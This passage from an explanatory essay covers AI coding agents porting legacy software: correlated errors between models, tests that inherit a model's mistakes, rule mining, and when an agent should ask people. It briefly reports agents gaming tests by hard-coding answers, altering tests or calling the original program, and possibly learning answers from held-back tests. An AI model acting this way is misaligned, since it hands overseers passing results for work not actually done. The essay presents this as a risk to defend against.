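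None of the functions was longer than ten lines. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, which are well behind today's best, so current models probably make the division mistake less often. The reviewers also had only the text of the two functions, whereas an agent that ran both would immediately see that one returns 2 and the other 2.5.

### Review by current models

Newer models still have trouble judging finished code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, requests for changes to real Python projects. It then had each model review 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones. Each wrong implementation was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request.

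The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The tasks were to add features rather than port old programs, so the figures may not apply exactly to ports. A reviewer of a port has an advantage, because it can compare the new code with the old.

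Uncaught mistakes also make later work worse. Cuadron and Gupta arranged the requests in chains of 20, each building on the code that the agent had left behind. A request was about twice as likely to fail if the code it built on was already broken. On average, the agents finished 51% of the chains with every test passing. They finished 59% when an outside check reported each failure, without details, and they had one chance to repair it.

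### Why the same model's tests share its mistakes

An agent's tests can repeat its mistakes, just as its opinion can, if it takes the expected results from its own reading of the original program. Suppose an agent misreads the savings program and thinks that it rounds. The agent writes a port that pays 8p on £1,400, then a test with 8p as the expected result, and the test passes. Rerunning the test would not reveal the mistake.

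Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026). They had five models solve programming exercises, kept solutions that gave some wrong answers, and asked the models for tests. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone. A language model produces each word based on the text before it, so a mistake in the code makes a matching mistake in the test more likely. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

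An owner can avoid some of this by having the tests written before the port, or in a separate session without access to the port. But the 25% shows that this is not enough. The researchers had chosen faults that were fairly hard to expose. Also, a model that misunderstands a task once may misunderstand it the same way again.

### Independent programmers make the same mistakes

People have this problem too. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking the majority's answer. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same case only once in a million.

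Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program.

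Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from simple gaps in reasoning. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. They do if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The specification was clear on this point, so a better one would not have helped.

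Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of describing it inaccurately. A repeat with AI agents has since reached a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced programs that passed the first 200 tests. On a million more tests, two or more of these programs failed the same test 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs from different companies' models made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be smaller.

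Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 tests and a majority vote among three failed 131. The worst program failed 10,469 tests and the worst trio failed 419, so voting was very good at removing mistakes that only one program made, but it could not remove a mistake that two of the three shared.

### How much a second model helps

Different language models make many of the same errors on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. On one set of results, mostly from multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the three wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time.

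In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 problems to measure how much shared failures reduce the benefit of voting among programs. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or instructions.

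A second model can also review code. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) in a small experiment. Two reviews by the model that wrote the items, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of these with a review by a different model raised the figure to 56.7%. However, this combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer.

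The benefit also depends on how carefully the first model worked. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that self-review had opposite effects for Codex GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its explanation is that Claude had already caught most of the errors a reviewer could find, while Codex had left more to correct.

### What the code does and what the model expects

A model can take a test's expected result from the code or from its own idea of what the program is for. Research has found that models do both, and each causes problems in a different situation.

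In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) found that four models, all now old, mainly wrote tests that matched what the program did, including its faults. The models did better when the code had meaningful names, which gave them some evidence of its purpose.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in 145 past changes to three large open-source projects, then had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write tests for the faulty versions. Between 8% and 17% of the tests locked the fault in, meaning they passed on the faulty code and would fail once somebody corrected it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and ordinary test-writing tools would have discarded those because they keep only tests that pass on the current code. After many later changes to the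 projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that locked in a fault still did so.

Models also write tests for what they expect a program to do, which may differ from what it does. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) changed the behaviour of programs to see whether a model's tests would change too. Charoosaei and colleagues, summarising the study, report that many of the tests still matched the original behaviour. If a bank's program has an unusual rule for fractions of a penny, a model might write tests that expect ordinary rounding, since it has probably seen many programs that round.

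Expectations can also add requirements nobody stated. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) gives the example of a sorting test that requires equal items to appear in a particular order, and so can reject a program that meets its specification. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) asked a model to derive rules from a short work request. The rules were accurate but missed the unusual cases the request had left out. When the researchers pressed the model to cover those cases, it began to invent the expected results.

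For the savings program, suppose that the port wrongly rounds:

| Source of the expected result | Payment on £1,400 | Verdict on the faulty port | What the test is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the old program | 7p | Fails | Checking the port |
| A model's belief that banks round | 8p | Passes | Raising a question about the old program |
| Running the port | 8p | Passes | Detecting later changes to the port |

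Tests that take their expected results from the old program are therefore right for checking a port, but they can't find the old program's mistakes. A test based on what the model expects might find one, but an agent that treats it as a test of the port will change correct payments until the test passes. The bank should keep the two kinds of test separate and use the second only to produce questions for somebody to answer. Tests that take their expected results from the port are useful only after another check has shown that the port is right.

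### How a passing suite can mislead

Even results taken from the old program can be wrong if there is a mistake in the recording. Suppose a tester records the savings program on a copy of the system whose table of interest rates is empty. The program pays 0p interest on every account, and the tests record 0p as the correct result. An agent that follows these tests will write a port that pays no interest. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) lists related faults in tests that models wrote from specifications, including misreading a sentence, requiring an exact value that was only incidental, and relying on a result that depends on timing.

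*Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that records an application's interface, writes tests for it, and gives both to an agent that rebuilds the application. It reports two cases in which a test captured an artifact of how somebody had measured the application, and an agent then built that artifact into the new version. In October 2026 Fawcett withdrew several of the report's claims. The automatic rules meant to restrain the agent could be bypassed, and one of them had crashed every time it ran. Fawcett also withdrew the claim that a stronger model had reliably followed the process.

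One observation still holds after the corrections. The agent was supposed to build only what a failing visible test required. In one run it followed this rule, left out a page that no visible test covered, and failed a test that Fawcett had held back. In another it broke the rule, built everything at once, and passed. These are only two runs, and the agent that passed may have learned the answer from the held-back test, which printed the expected result when it failed. Fawcett tried to fix this, but agents could still run the held-back tests. The failure of the agent that followed the rule is easy to understand, though, because its visible tests did not fully describe the application.

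Agents can also pass tests without doing the task. They might write the expected answers into the program, alter the tests, or have the port call the original. Hidden tests are the best defence against both this and honest mistakes. In Cuadron and Gupta's main trial, agents submitted a request when they believed it was finished, and hidden tests then rejected between 16% and 34% of requests, depending on the model. These rates count all incorrect work, whether or not the agent cheated, and some of the failures came from earlier mistakes still in the code.

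### Checks that do not depend on the agent

The old program is the most independent check on a port, because it existed before the agent and does not share its misreadings. The agent must not be able to change the old program or the software that compares the results. Ideally, the agent should not choose all the inputs either, since an agent that has misunderstood how the program handles fractions of a penny may never think to test them. Random inputs avoid this problem. If a port rounds when it should truncate, half of all balances will reveal the error, so a test of ten random balances would miss it only about once in 1,000 attempts. Comparing the two programs' outputs in this way, known as differential testing, gives much stronger evidence that the port is correct than the agent's opinion does.

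Held-back cases protect against a port that fits only the tests the agent has seen. They should run on a machine the agent cannot reach, and the agent should learn as little as possible from the result. Withholding details slows repair, though. Cuadron and Gupta found that naming a failing test once helped two models about as much as telling them three times only that their work was rejected. If the owner names the test, the case is no longer held back and needs a replacement.

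A different model is only partly independent of the agent that wrote the port, so its approval is weak evidence. But it may suggest test inputs that the first agent missed. If it only suggests inputs, the errors the two models share matter less, because the old program can supply the expected results.

People who know the work can notice a case that the agent missed and the recorded data doesn't contain, as Canada's pay advisors might have done for Phoenix. They can help without finding the faulty line or being right every time. When Cuadron and Gupta wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, the share of projects the agents completed fell by at most two percentage points. But these people should judge the port's results from their own experience. If they learn the bank's rules from the agent's summary of the code, they will probably approve any misreadings in it.

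## Can an agent tell a rule from a mistake?

An agent can often find behaviour that looks wrong, but it can seldom tell from the code alone whether anyone intended it. It needs evidence of intent, which it can look for first in the rest of the code and then in laws, contracts and records. The bank can classify the 7p without such evidence, but needs the evidence to know whether it has been underpaying customers by accident.

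### Exceptions to a common practice

Engler, Chen and colleagues showed in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001) how to find mistakes in a program without a specification. They inferred from the code what its programmers must have believed, then looked for contradictions between those beliefs. One Linux driver checked whether a pointer (the address of something in memory) was empty and, if it was, used the same pointer to print an error message. The check makes sense only if the pointer can be empty, but printing the message requires a pointer that isn't, so one of the two lines must be wrong whatever the driver is for.

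Most mistakes do not contradict themselves so neatly, so the researchers also looked for exceptions to common practices. If programmers nearly always check whether a certain function has failed, the few places that skip the check are suspects. Engler and colleagues ranked the suspects with the score

*z* = (*e*/*n* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *n* is the number of places where the practice could apply and *e* is the number that follow it. They usually set *p*₀ to 0.9. The score then measures how far the share that follows the practice lies above 90%, in units of the variation that chance would produce.

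| Places | Places that follow the practice | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 998 | 0.098 / 0.0095 | 10.3 |
| 30 | 28 | 0.033 / 0.055 | 0.6 |

Each row has two exceptions, but those in the first row are much more likely to be mistakes. A person reads the list from the top and stops when too many reports are false alarms. In the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems, the search for unchecked failures found 195 bugs and gave 37 false alarms.

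### Deliberate exceptions and copied mistakes

The score measures how unusual an exception is, and a deliberate exemption can be just as unusual as a mistake. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a telephone company's program that rejects orders from suspended accounts but accepts an order to disconnect the service. Suppose the company has 1,000 such checks, and 998 of them reject suspended accounts. The two that handle disconnections would score 10.3 and go to the top of the list. If an agent "corrected" them, customers with suspended accounts could no longer cancel. Ahmed and Galib report seeing a translation that compiled but lost a suspended-account exemption in use for 15 years.

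Engler and colleagues had a similar problem with a different checker, which looked for contradictions rather than using the score. It searched for operating system code that used addresses from ordinary programs without the usual security precautions. The largest source of false alarms was code that deliberately skipped the precautions when the request came from the operating system. The researchers could exclude these cases because programmers had marked them with variable names such as `from_user`. A COBOL paragraph named `DISCONNECT-EXEMPTION` would help an agent in the same way, but a missing `ROUNDED` has no name to show whether the programmer left it out deliberately.

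A common practice can also be wrong. One of the Linux mistakes appeared in 20 places because programmers had copied and pasted it. If a bank's programmers had copied a line that mistakenly left out `ROUNDED` that often, truncating fractions would look like the bank's practice and correct rounding would look like the exception. Other practices continue after the reason for them is gone. In one commercial system, four places checked whether a function had failed, although the function never returned a result. An earlier version could fail, and later programmers kept copying the check.

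### Learning rules from a running program

Specification mining automatically infers a program's rules from its code or behaviour. Engler and colleagues describe an early tool, Daikon, that starts with a list of simple candidate rules, for example that one variable is never greater than another. It monitors runs of the program, discards each candidate that a run violates, and proposes the rest as rules.

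For the savings program, such a tool might propose that the daily payment is never more than the balance times the rate divided by 365. This is true for every positive balance, because the program always truncates the result. But if the programmer forgot `ROUNDED`, the proposed rule describes a mistake.

More data would make the tool more confident without making it any more likely to be right. If the program pays a million accounts in one night and cuts the fraction every time, Engler and colleagues' score for the practice is

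(1 − 0.9) / √(0.09/1,000,000) ≈ 333.

Yet all one million payments come from one line that one person wrote, so they are only one piece of evidence about what the bank intended. To judge intent, an agent should count separate decisions by programmers and leave out repeated runs and pasted copies.

*From Uncertainty to Belief* (Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues, 2006) improved on counting by combining several kinds of evidence in a factor graph, a model that estimates how likely each candidate rule is given all the evidence. Other evidence can then support a pattern that is too rare to be convincing by itself. But the method still infers the rules from the program, so it would have difficulty recognizing a mistake repeated throughout the program.

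### Agents that write the rules down first

Language models can use names, comments and general business knowledge as well as counts. Some recent tools have agents write down the old system's rules before writing any new code.

AgentModernize divides the work among four agents. The first lists the rules in the old code. The second arranges them in a graph of operations, with the conditions that must hold before and after each one. The third writes a Python program from the graph, and the fourth tests that program and returns any failures for repair, up to three times. Ahmed and Galib tried this on eight invented programs of 195 to 310 lines, seven from telecommunications and one from banking. The programs contained 106 rules, 42 of which were only implicit in the code, for example in a default value.

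With GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, the graphs captured 92.3% of the rules on average, but the new programs passed only 23.0% of their tests. Ahmed and Galib compared the full process with a single prompt that asked for the new program directly:

| Model | Tests passed with the four agents | Tests passed with a single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 7.8% | 16.0% |

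The two stronger models did better with a single prompt, though neither reached 23.0%. Ahmed and Galib think stronger models write good enough code on the first attempt that repairs do more harm than good. In one billing program, the agents' repairs fixed two rules and broke seven others.

But GPT-5.3-codex is probably no worse than GPT-4o-mini at preserving business rules. Some of the zero scores came from code that could not run, for example because it used the wrong library version. The test scores are therefore a poor measure of how well the agents understood the rules.

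The 92.3% is more relevant, but it doesn't show that the agents could tell rules from mistakes, because the benchmark only gives credit for finding the rules that its designer put into the programs. The number of rules was also open to dispute. In a 248-line program, the agent found all 12 rules on the designer's list and proposed 13 more, which Ahmed and Galib call plausible.

A COBOL rule may also lie outside the part of the program that an agent is reading. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoSTAR* that COBOL defines data in one division and puts instructions in another. The line that calculates the daily interest doesn't mention pence. If the program works in pounds, that line cuts the result to whole pence because the definition of `DAILY-INTEREST`, perhaps thousands of lines away, allows two decimal places. With four, the same line would keep hundredths of a penny. Lin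 and colleagues trained small models to explain the relevant definitions before summarising a section of code. In tests on a company's confidential COBOL, an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way scored about 4% higher for accuracy and 8% higher for completeness than the much larger model the company was using.

### Leaving gaps for people to fill

de Macedo and da Costa (2026), in *Reversa*, describe a tool that labels each recovered claim as confirmed, inferred or a gap. A confirmed claim has direct evidence in the code or another document the tool can check. An inferred one rests on something weaker, such as a name or a recurring pattern. A gap is something the agents could not settle, and it becomes a question for a person. Leaving a gap is often better than guessing, because wrong documentation can harm a model's understanding of code more than missing documentation does, according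 to research that de Macedo and da Costa cite.

They tried Reversa on a small COBOL program for a cash machine, written for teaching. Of its 517 claims, the agents marked 490 as confirmed, 24 as inferred and three as gaps. Counting each inferred claim as half gives a confidence index of

(490 + 24/2) / 517 ≈ 97.1%.

The agents assigned the labels and no outsider checked them, so this figure is not an accuracy rate. The process also recorded ten gaps across the whole project. A person settled five of these, including all three critical ones. Three remained open, and the team excluded the other two from the project. De Macedo and da Costa had not finished checking that the new program matched the old one.

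The word "confirmed" could mislead an owner. An agent could confirm that the savings program cuts off fractions by pointing to the line and the data definition, but these are good evidence of what the program does and very little evidence of what the bank wanted. A more useful record would label each behaviour twice, once for whether the code does it and once for whether anybody intended it. *Executable Code Knowledge*, a 2026 paper that describes a related tool, sensibly suggests letting reverse engineering propose candidate rules but treating them as authoritative only after people have reviewed them.

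### Evidence outside the code

The bank may have other records that bear on the missing word. The same type of record could count for or against a deliberate cut:

| Source | Would suggest a rule | Would suggest a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | A rule of the time that told banks to ignore fractions of a penny | A rule that required the nearest penny |
| Contracts and leaflets | "We disregard fractions of a penny" | A worked example that shows 8p |
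| Change records | A request to remove `ROUNDED` | A note that the line came from a program for whole-penny fees |
| Complaints | Replies that explain and defend the cut | Refunds to everyone who complained |
| Other programs | One that adds the cut fractions to an account for that purpose | One that corrects the interest at the end of the year |

An agent can combine this evidence by estimating how likely each item would be if the behavior were a rule and if it were a mistake. Suppose it starts by treating the two as equally likely. A programmer told to truncate would always leave out `ROUNDED`, and one told to round might forget it one time in 50. The missing word then makes a rule 50 times as likely as a mistake, or about 98% probable.

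Next the agent finds a leaflet from the account's launch, which says that £1,400 earns 8p a day. A bank that meant to round would print that figure. A bank that meant to cut might still print it one time in 20, because the leaflet's writer could have used a calculator. The odds of a deliberate cut therefore fall by a factor of 20, from 50:1 to 2.5:1, which is a probability of about 71%.

The inputs here are invented. A real agent would have to estimate them, perhaps from how often the bank's programmers had forgotten the word elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that the items are independent. If the leaflet showed 7p because its writer had copied the figure from the program, the leaflet would add no evidence.

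To tell whether an old payment was a mistake, an agent needs to know which law applied to it. A payment made in 1998 may have been correct under the law at the time, and a new law may include transitional rules that keep the old treatment for some people. An agent that compared every old payment with today's law would report many correct payments as mistakes. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) compares research projects that turn law into code, and several of them did not vary the date of the law from case to case.

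### The French income tax

France's tax office, the DGFiP, calculates income tax with a program it updates every year as the law changes. The rules are written in M, a language the office designed in 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) describes how Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko rebuilt the system around those rules so that people outside the office could reproduce the calculation.

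After repeated requests from the public, the office had published most of the rules, which came to 92,000 lines for 2018. It had not published its tests or the 35,000 lines of C that run the rules several times with different inputs. The office feared that attackers might exploit weaknesses in the C code. Without that code, nobody outside the office could calculate every household's tax correctly.

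The researchers also had to work out what instructions in M do, which took more than a year. They began by entering invented households into the office's public tax simulator and adjusting their account of M until its results matched the simulator's. Once this work had earned the office's trust, the office let them read its compiler's source code on its premises, but they could not take any information away.

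Some of what they found looks like a mistake. In M, a box that the taxpayer leaves blank has no value. Blank plus 5 is 5, but blank times 5 is blank, because the old compiler computes each formula twice, once with the real numbers and once with a marker for each box, 0 for blank and 1 for filled in. Adding the markers 0 and 1 gives 1, so the sum counts as filled in. Multiplying them gives 0, so the product counts as blank. Later rules depend on this behavior, whether or not anyone chose it in 1990. They include `+ 0` after a value that may be blank, which turns the blank into a zero.

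M also rounds unusually. It adds 0.50005, instead of the usual 0.5, to a positive number before dropping the fraction, so 7.49996 becomes 8. When M truncates, it first adds a millionth. Both additions are probably there to absorb the tiny errors of binary fractions, like the one that turned £1.15 into 114p in Java, but an agent might take them for mistakes.

Merigoux and colleagues rewrote the C code in a small new language, M++, and built a compiler, Mlang, for both M and M++. They could then change one feature of the arithmetic at a time to see whether the computed tax depended on it. Every test still passed when they used far more precise numbers, but some results were wrong when they changed how each arithmetic operation was rounded. An agent could test any suspicious detail of an old program the same way. This would show whether the tested results depend on the detail, but not why somebody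 put it there.

The researchers validated Mlang with tests that the office's lawyers write by hand each year, and it matched all 476 usable cases. It also matched 1,267 cases the researchers made by randomly altering the lawyers' tests, but these were too similar to the originals to cover many new situations. The researchers then used a fuzzer to generate about 30,000 more cases and reduced them to 275, which covered many more tax situations and exposed a few bugs in Mlang. They never received the tests for the special rules that apply when the office adjusts a tax bill after an audit. As of September 2022, Mlang passed all the office's private tests for income earned from 2018 to 2021, according to MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*.

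MLanguage warns that matching the old results does not show that the rules follow the law. The lawyers' tests may offer some evidence of whether they do, but only if the lawyers worked out the expected results from the law rather than copying them from the program.

To check the rules against the law, someone has to rewrite them from the legal text and compare the results. Researchers did this for French family benefits in Catala, a language for turning law into code. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* reports that their version agreed with the official benefits simulator and revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, a program for calculating French taxes and benefits. When two versions disagree, someone can read the relevant law to see which is right. An agent could write the new version, but it might misread the law, so a lawyer would still have to settle each disagreement.

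By 2020 the tax office was officially moving to Mlang. The original public copy became read-only in January 2026, and code.gouv.fr's *Mlang* now lists a copy under the office's name, which suggests that the office has taken over maintaining it.

### Code as evidence of a goal

AI alignment researchers have studied the similar problem of how a machine should act when its instructions may not match what people want. *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, concerns robots that follow a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. A designer writes the formula with certain situations in mind, so it may give bad results in others. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross a map to reach a target. Its designer scored grass and dirt but didn't consider lava, because none of the maps used in the design contained any. A robot that took the formula literally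 would walk through lava.

The researchers had the robot treat the formula as evidence about the real goal:

*P*(real goal | formula) ∝ *P*(formula | real goal) × *P*(real goal).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A formula is likely, given some real goal, if it would have led to good results for that goal on the designer's maps. Those maps had no lava, so the formula is equally likely whether the designer wants to avoid lava or doesn't care about it. The robot therefore stays unsure about lava and plans a cautious route around it.

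An old program can be evidence in the same way, strong for the situations its programmers had in mind and weak for others. Suppose that the bank wrote its savings program when interest rates were about 10%, and consider a balance of £1,400:

| Yearly rate | Exact daily interest | Program pays | Share lost to the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.36p | 38p | 0.9% |
| 2% | 7.67p | 7p | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.38p | 0p | 100% |

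A bank might well have decided that fractions of a penny were too small to bother with when the interest rate was 10%, but at 0.1% the same line of code pays nothing on any balance below £3,650. Even if the bank meant to drop the fractions, the code is poor evidence that it meant to pay most small savers no interest. An agent that finds behaviour like this should look up what conditions were when the line was written.

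*Inverse Reward Design* assumes that the formula worked well in the situations its designer considered, but a program with a forgotten word may have been wrong from the first night it ran. An agent using this method would therefore trust old code too much. The method also assumes a single designer with a single goal, while a legacy system may contain the work of hundreds of people who wanted different things.

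### What people have left alone

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes how to infer what people want from how they have left their surroundings. Suppose a robot enters a room where a fragile vase stands intact on the shortest path across the room. If the person who lives there did not care about the vase, they would probably have knocked it over by now. The robot can infer, without being told, that it should walk around the vase too.

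The method considers many possible sets of preferences. For each one, it works out how likely a person with those preferences would have been to leave the room as it is:

*P*(room | preferences) = the sum of *P*(history | preferences) over every history that ends with this room.

The robot considers preferences more plausible if they make the actual state of the room more likely. It would learn very little from an intact vase in a corner where nobody walks, because the vase would have survived whether or not people cared about it.

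A rule that has lasted 30 years in a bank's code might seem to show that the bank wants it, but that depends on whether anyone would have noticed and removed an unwanted one. If the chance of that is 10% a year, an unwanted rule lasts 30 years with a probability of only

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%,

so its survival is good evidence that the bank wants it. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the figure is about 97%, and survival shows almost nothing. The missing fraction of a penny is closer to the second case, because few customers would recalculate their daily interest. So were the British state pension errors, which lasted for decades before anyone investigated.

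Unlike the person in the room, who can see the vase and walk around it, the people who maintain a legacy system may not know that a line exists, or may be afraid to change it. An agent can look for signs that somebody made a choice. If programmers have edited the interest line several times and left the cut in place, its survival is stronger evidence of a choice than if nobody has opened the file since 1985.

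Even a deliberate choice may reflect what was possible at the time. The French tax office wrote its unpublished code in C because it lacked the expertise to extend M, and the code was still in use 25 years later. The office agreed to replace the code once somebody offered it a better language, so an agent would have been wrong to infer that the office wanted its tax rules in C.

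## When should an agent keep, change or ask?

An agent may search the code and the archives and still be only 70% sure that a behaviour is a rule, yet it has to write something in the port. It can keep the behaviour, change it or ask somebody. The best choice depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### Comparing the three costs

Let *p* be the probability that somebody intended the behaviour or relies on it. Keeping it does harm only if it is an error, and changing it does harm only if it is a rule. The expected costs are:

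- Keep: (1 − *p*) × the harm of a retained error
- Change: *p* × the harm of breaking a rule
- Ask: staff time and delay

Suppose *p*, the probability that the behaviour is a rule rather than an error, is 0.7. Keeping an error would do £500,000 of harm, and breaking a rule would do £2 million. The expected cost of keeping the behaviour is 0.3 × £500,000 = £150,000, and the expected cost of changing it is 0.7 × £2 million = £1.4 million. If the agent could find out which it is by asking a question that costs £2,000, it should ask.

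If nobody is available to answer, the agent should keep the behaviour. With these harms, changing it is the better guess only when *p* is below

500,000 / (500,000 + 2,000,000) = 20%.

The question is worth £2,000 for almost any *p*. Guessing is cheaper only if *p* is above 99.6% or below 0.1%.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of reasoning to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and applies it to language models. Its agent imagines the possible answers to a question, works out what it would do after each, and asks only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's time. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, in tasks such as diagnosing illnesses and choosing flights, but none of the tasks involved code. Asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level would be simpler, but the right level depends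 on the stakes. Confidence of 70% may be enough to choose the order of columns in a report and far too little to change a pension.

A question is worth asking only if some answer would change the decision. Suppose that the expert who answers is wrong one time in ten. If the expert calls the behaviour a mistake, the probability that it is a rule falls from 70% to

(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 20.6%.

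This is still just above 20%, so the agent should keep the behaviour whatever the expert replies, and the £2,000 would be wasted. It would do better to ask for evidence that others can check, such as a memo or a regulation. It could also ask someone with the authority to decide what the bank does from now on, since that person would not need to remember what a programmer meant in 1985.

### Doubtful estimates and growing harm

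The 70% is a guess, but an imprecise figure may be good enough. If *p* could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, keeping the behaviour is still cheaper than changing it. But if *p* could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, whether keeping or changing is cheaper depends on the exact value, and the wrong choice could add £250,000 to the expected cost.

Overconfidence is more dangerous. An agent that puts *p* at 99.9% would not ask, because it would expect keeping the behaviour to cost only £500. If only 90% of the behaviours it gives that probability are really rules, the expected cost is actually £50,000. Agents on Legacy-Bench were usually confident about work that had failed, so the bank should have experts check a random sample of the behaviours its agent was sure about.

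Harm also depends on how long the error lasts. An error that does £100,000 of damage a year does £500,000 in five years and £2 million in 20. At £2 million, changing the behaviour is the better guess whenever *p* is below 50%, rather than below 20%. Keeping the behaviour while waiting for an answer costs an expected £30,000 a year, or about £82 a day, so a month's wait costs more than asking the question.

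### Thousands of questions and few experts

Suppose that an agent raises 5,000 questions about a bank's system, and two experts can settle five a week between them. They would need about 19 years. The agent should first combine questions with the same answer, such as those about 20 pasted copies of one line. It can then rank the rest by how much expected harm an answer would prevent for each hour of an expert's time. In these invented examples, the harm prevented is the cost of the agent's best guess:

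| Behaviour | *p* | Cost of keeping | Cost of changing | Expert hours | Harm prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fee for repaying a loan early | 70% | £150,000 | £1.4 million | 20 | £7,500 |
| A year-end tax calculation | 99% | £200,000 | £49.5 million | 40 | £5,000 |
| The order of accounts in a report | 50% | £2,000 | £3,000 | 2 | £1,000 |

The agent is least sure about the report, but asking about it is the lowest priority. It is nearly certain about the tax calculation but should still ask, because an error there would cause £20 million of harm.

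A ranking like this is only approximate. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. Each agent can search the records, do work that does not depend on the missing answer, or submit a question. The paper proves that no ranking based on each task alone is always best, because which question should be answered first depends on the others waiting. Its method compares tasks in pairs. Across 864 simulated cases, the method's loss averaged within 0.07% of the minimum possible and was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules.

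An agent can also use the model to decide when to stop searching. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the archive contains the change request, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. After one failure the next has a 17% chance, and after two failures 10%, so asking soon becomes the better choice. An agent with other work to do may be better off asking early, since it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, which is optimistic for a system whose experts have mostly retired.

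Needless questions also make people less careful with the important ones. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites long-standing research showing that frequent confirmation prompts make people less alert and too ready to trust the machine. Half of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) agreed that agents reduced their workload but also found at least five kinds of supervision very or extremely demanding.

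### Suspected illegality

An agent that suspects a behaviour is illegal should report it to a person, whatever the result of the calculation. The formula adds up harm without regard to who suffers it, so leaving an unlawful payment in place could score better than correcting it if the correction is expensive. Nobody at the bank has the right to accept that harm on the customers' behalf to save money. If the bank counted only its own money, underpaying customers would appear as a gain.

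The agent should not correct the behaviour by itself either. It may have misread the law or applied the wrong version of it. Even if the agent is right, a silent correction fixes only future payments. People who have already lost money would not find out, and the bank might never learn that it owes them money.

These reports should skip the ranking and go to someone outside the project with the power to stop a payment or a launch. Managers at Michigan's unemployment agency ignored a lawyer's warning about its fraud rules. A dated, written report with a named recipient makes a warning harder to ignore and easier for an auditor to find, though it would not have forced those managers to listen. Agents will raise some false alarms, so lawyers will want one report for each legal rule instead of one for each line of code.

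### The savings program

Suppose that the imaginary bank has a million savings accounts with varied balances. Rounding would pay a penny more than cutting on half of them, which comes to £5,000 a day or £1.825 million a year. Take the 71% estimate from the leaflet example as *p*, and suppose that a mistaken change would also cost £500,000 in repairs to the ledger. Over one year:

- Keeping the cut costs 0.29 × £1.825 million ≈ £529,000.
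- Rounding costs 0.71 × £2.325 million ≈ £1.65 million.

The agent should therefore make the port pay 7p and ask the bank about it. Each day without an answer costs an expected £1,450, so the question should be near the top of the list.

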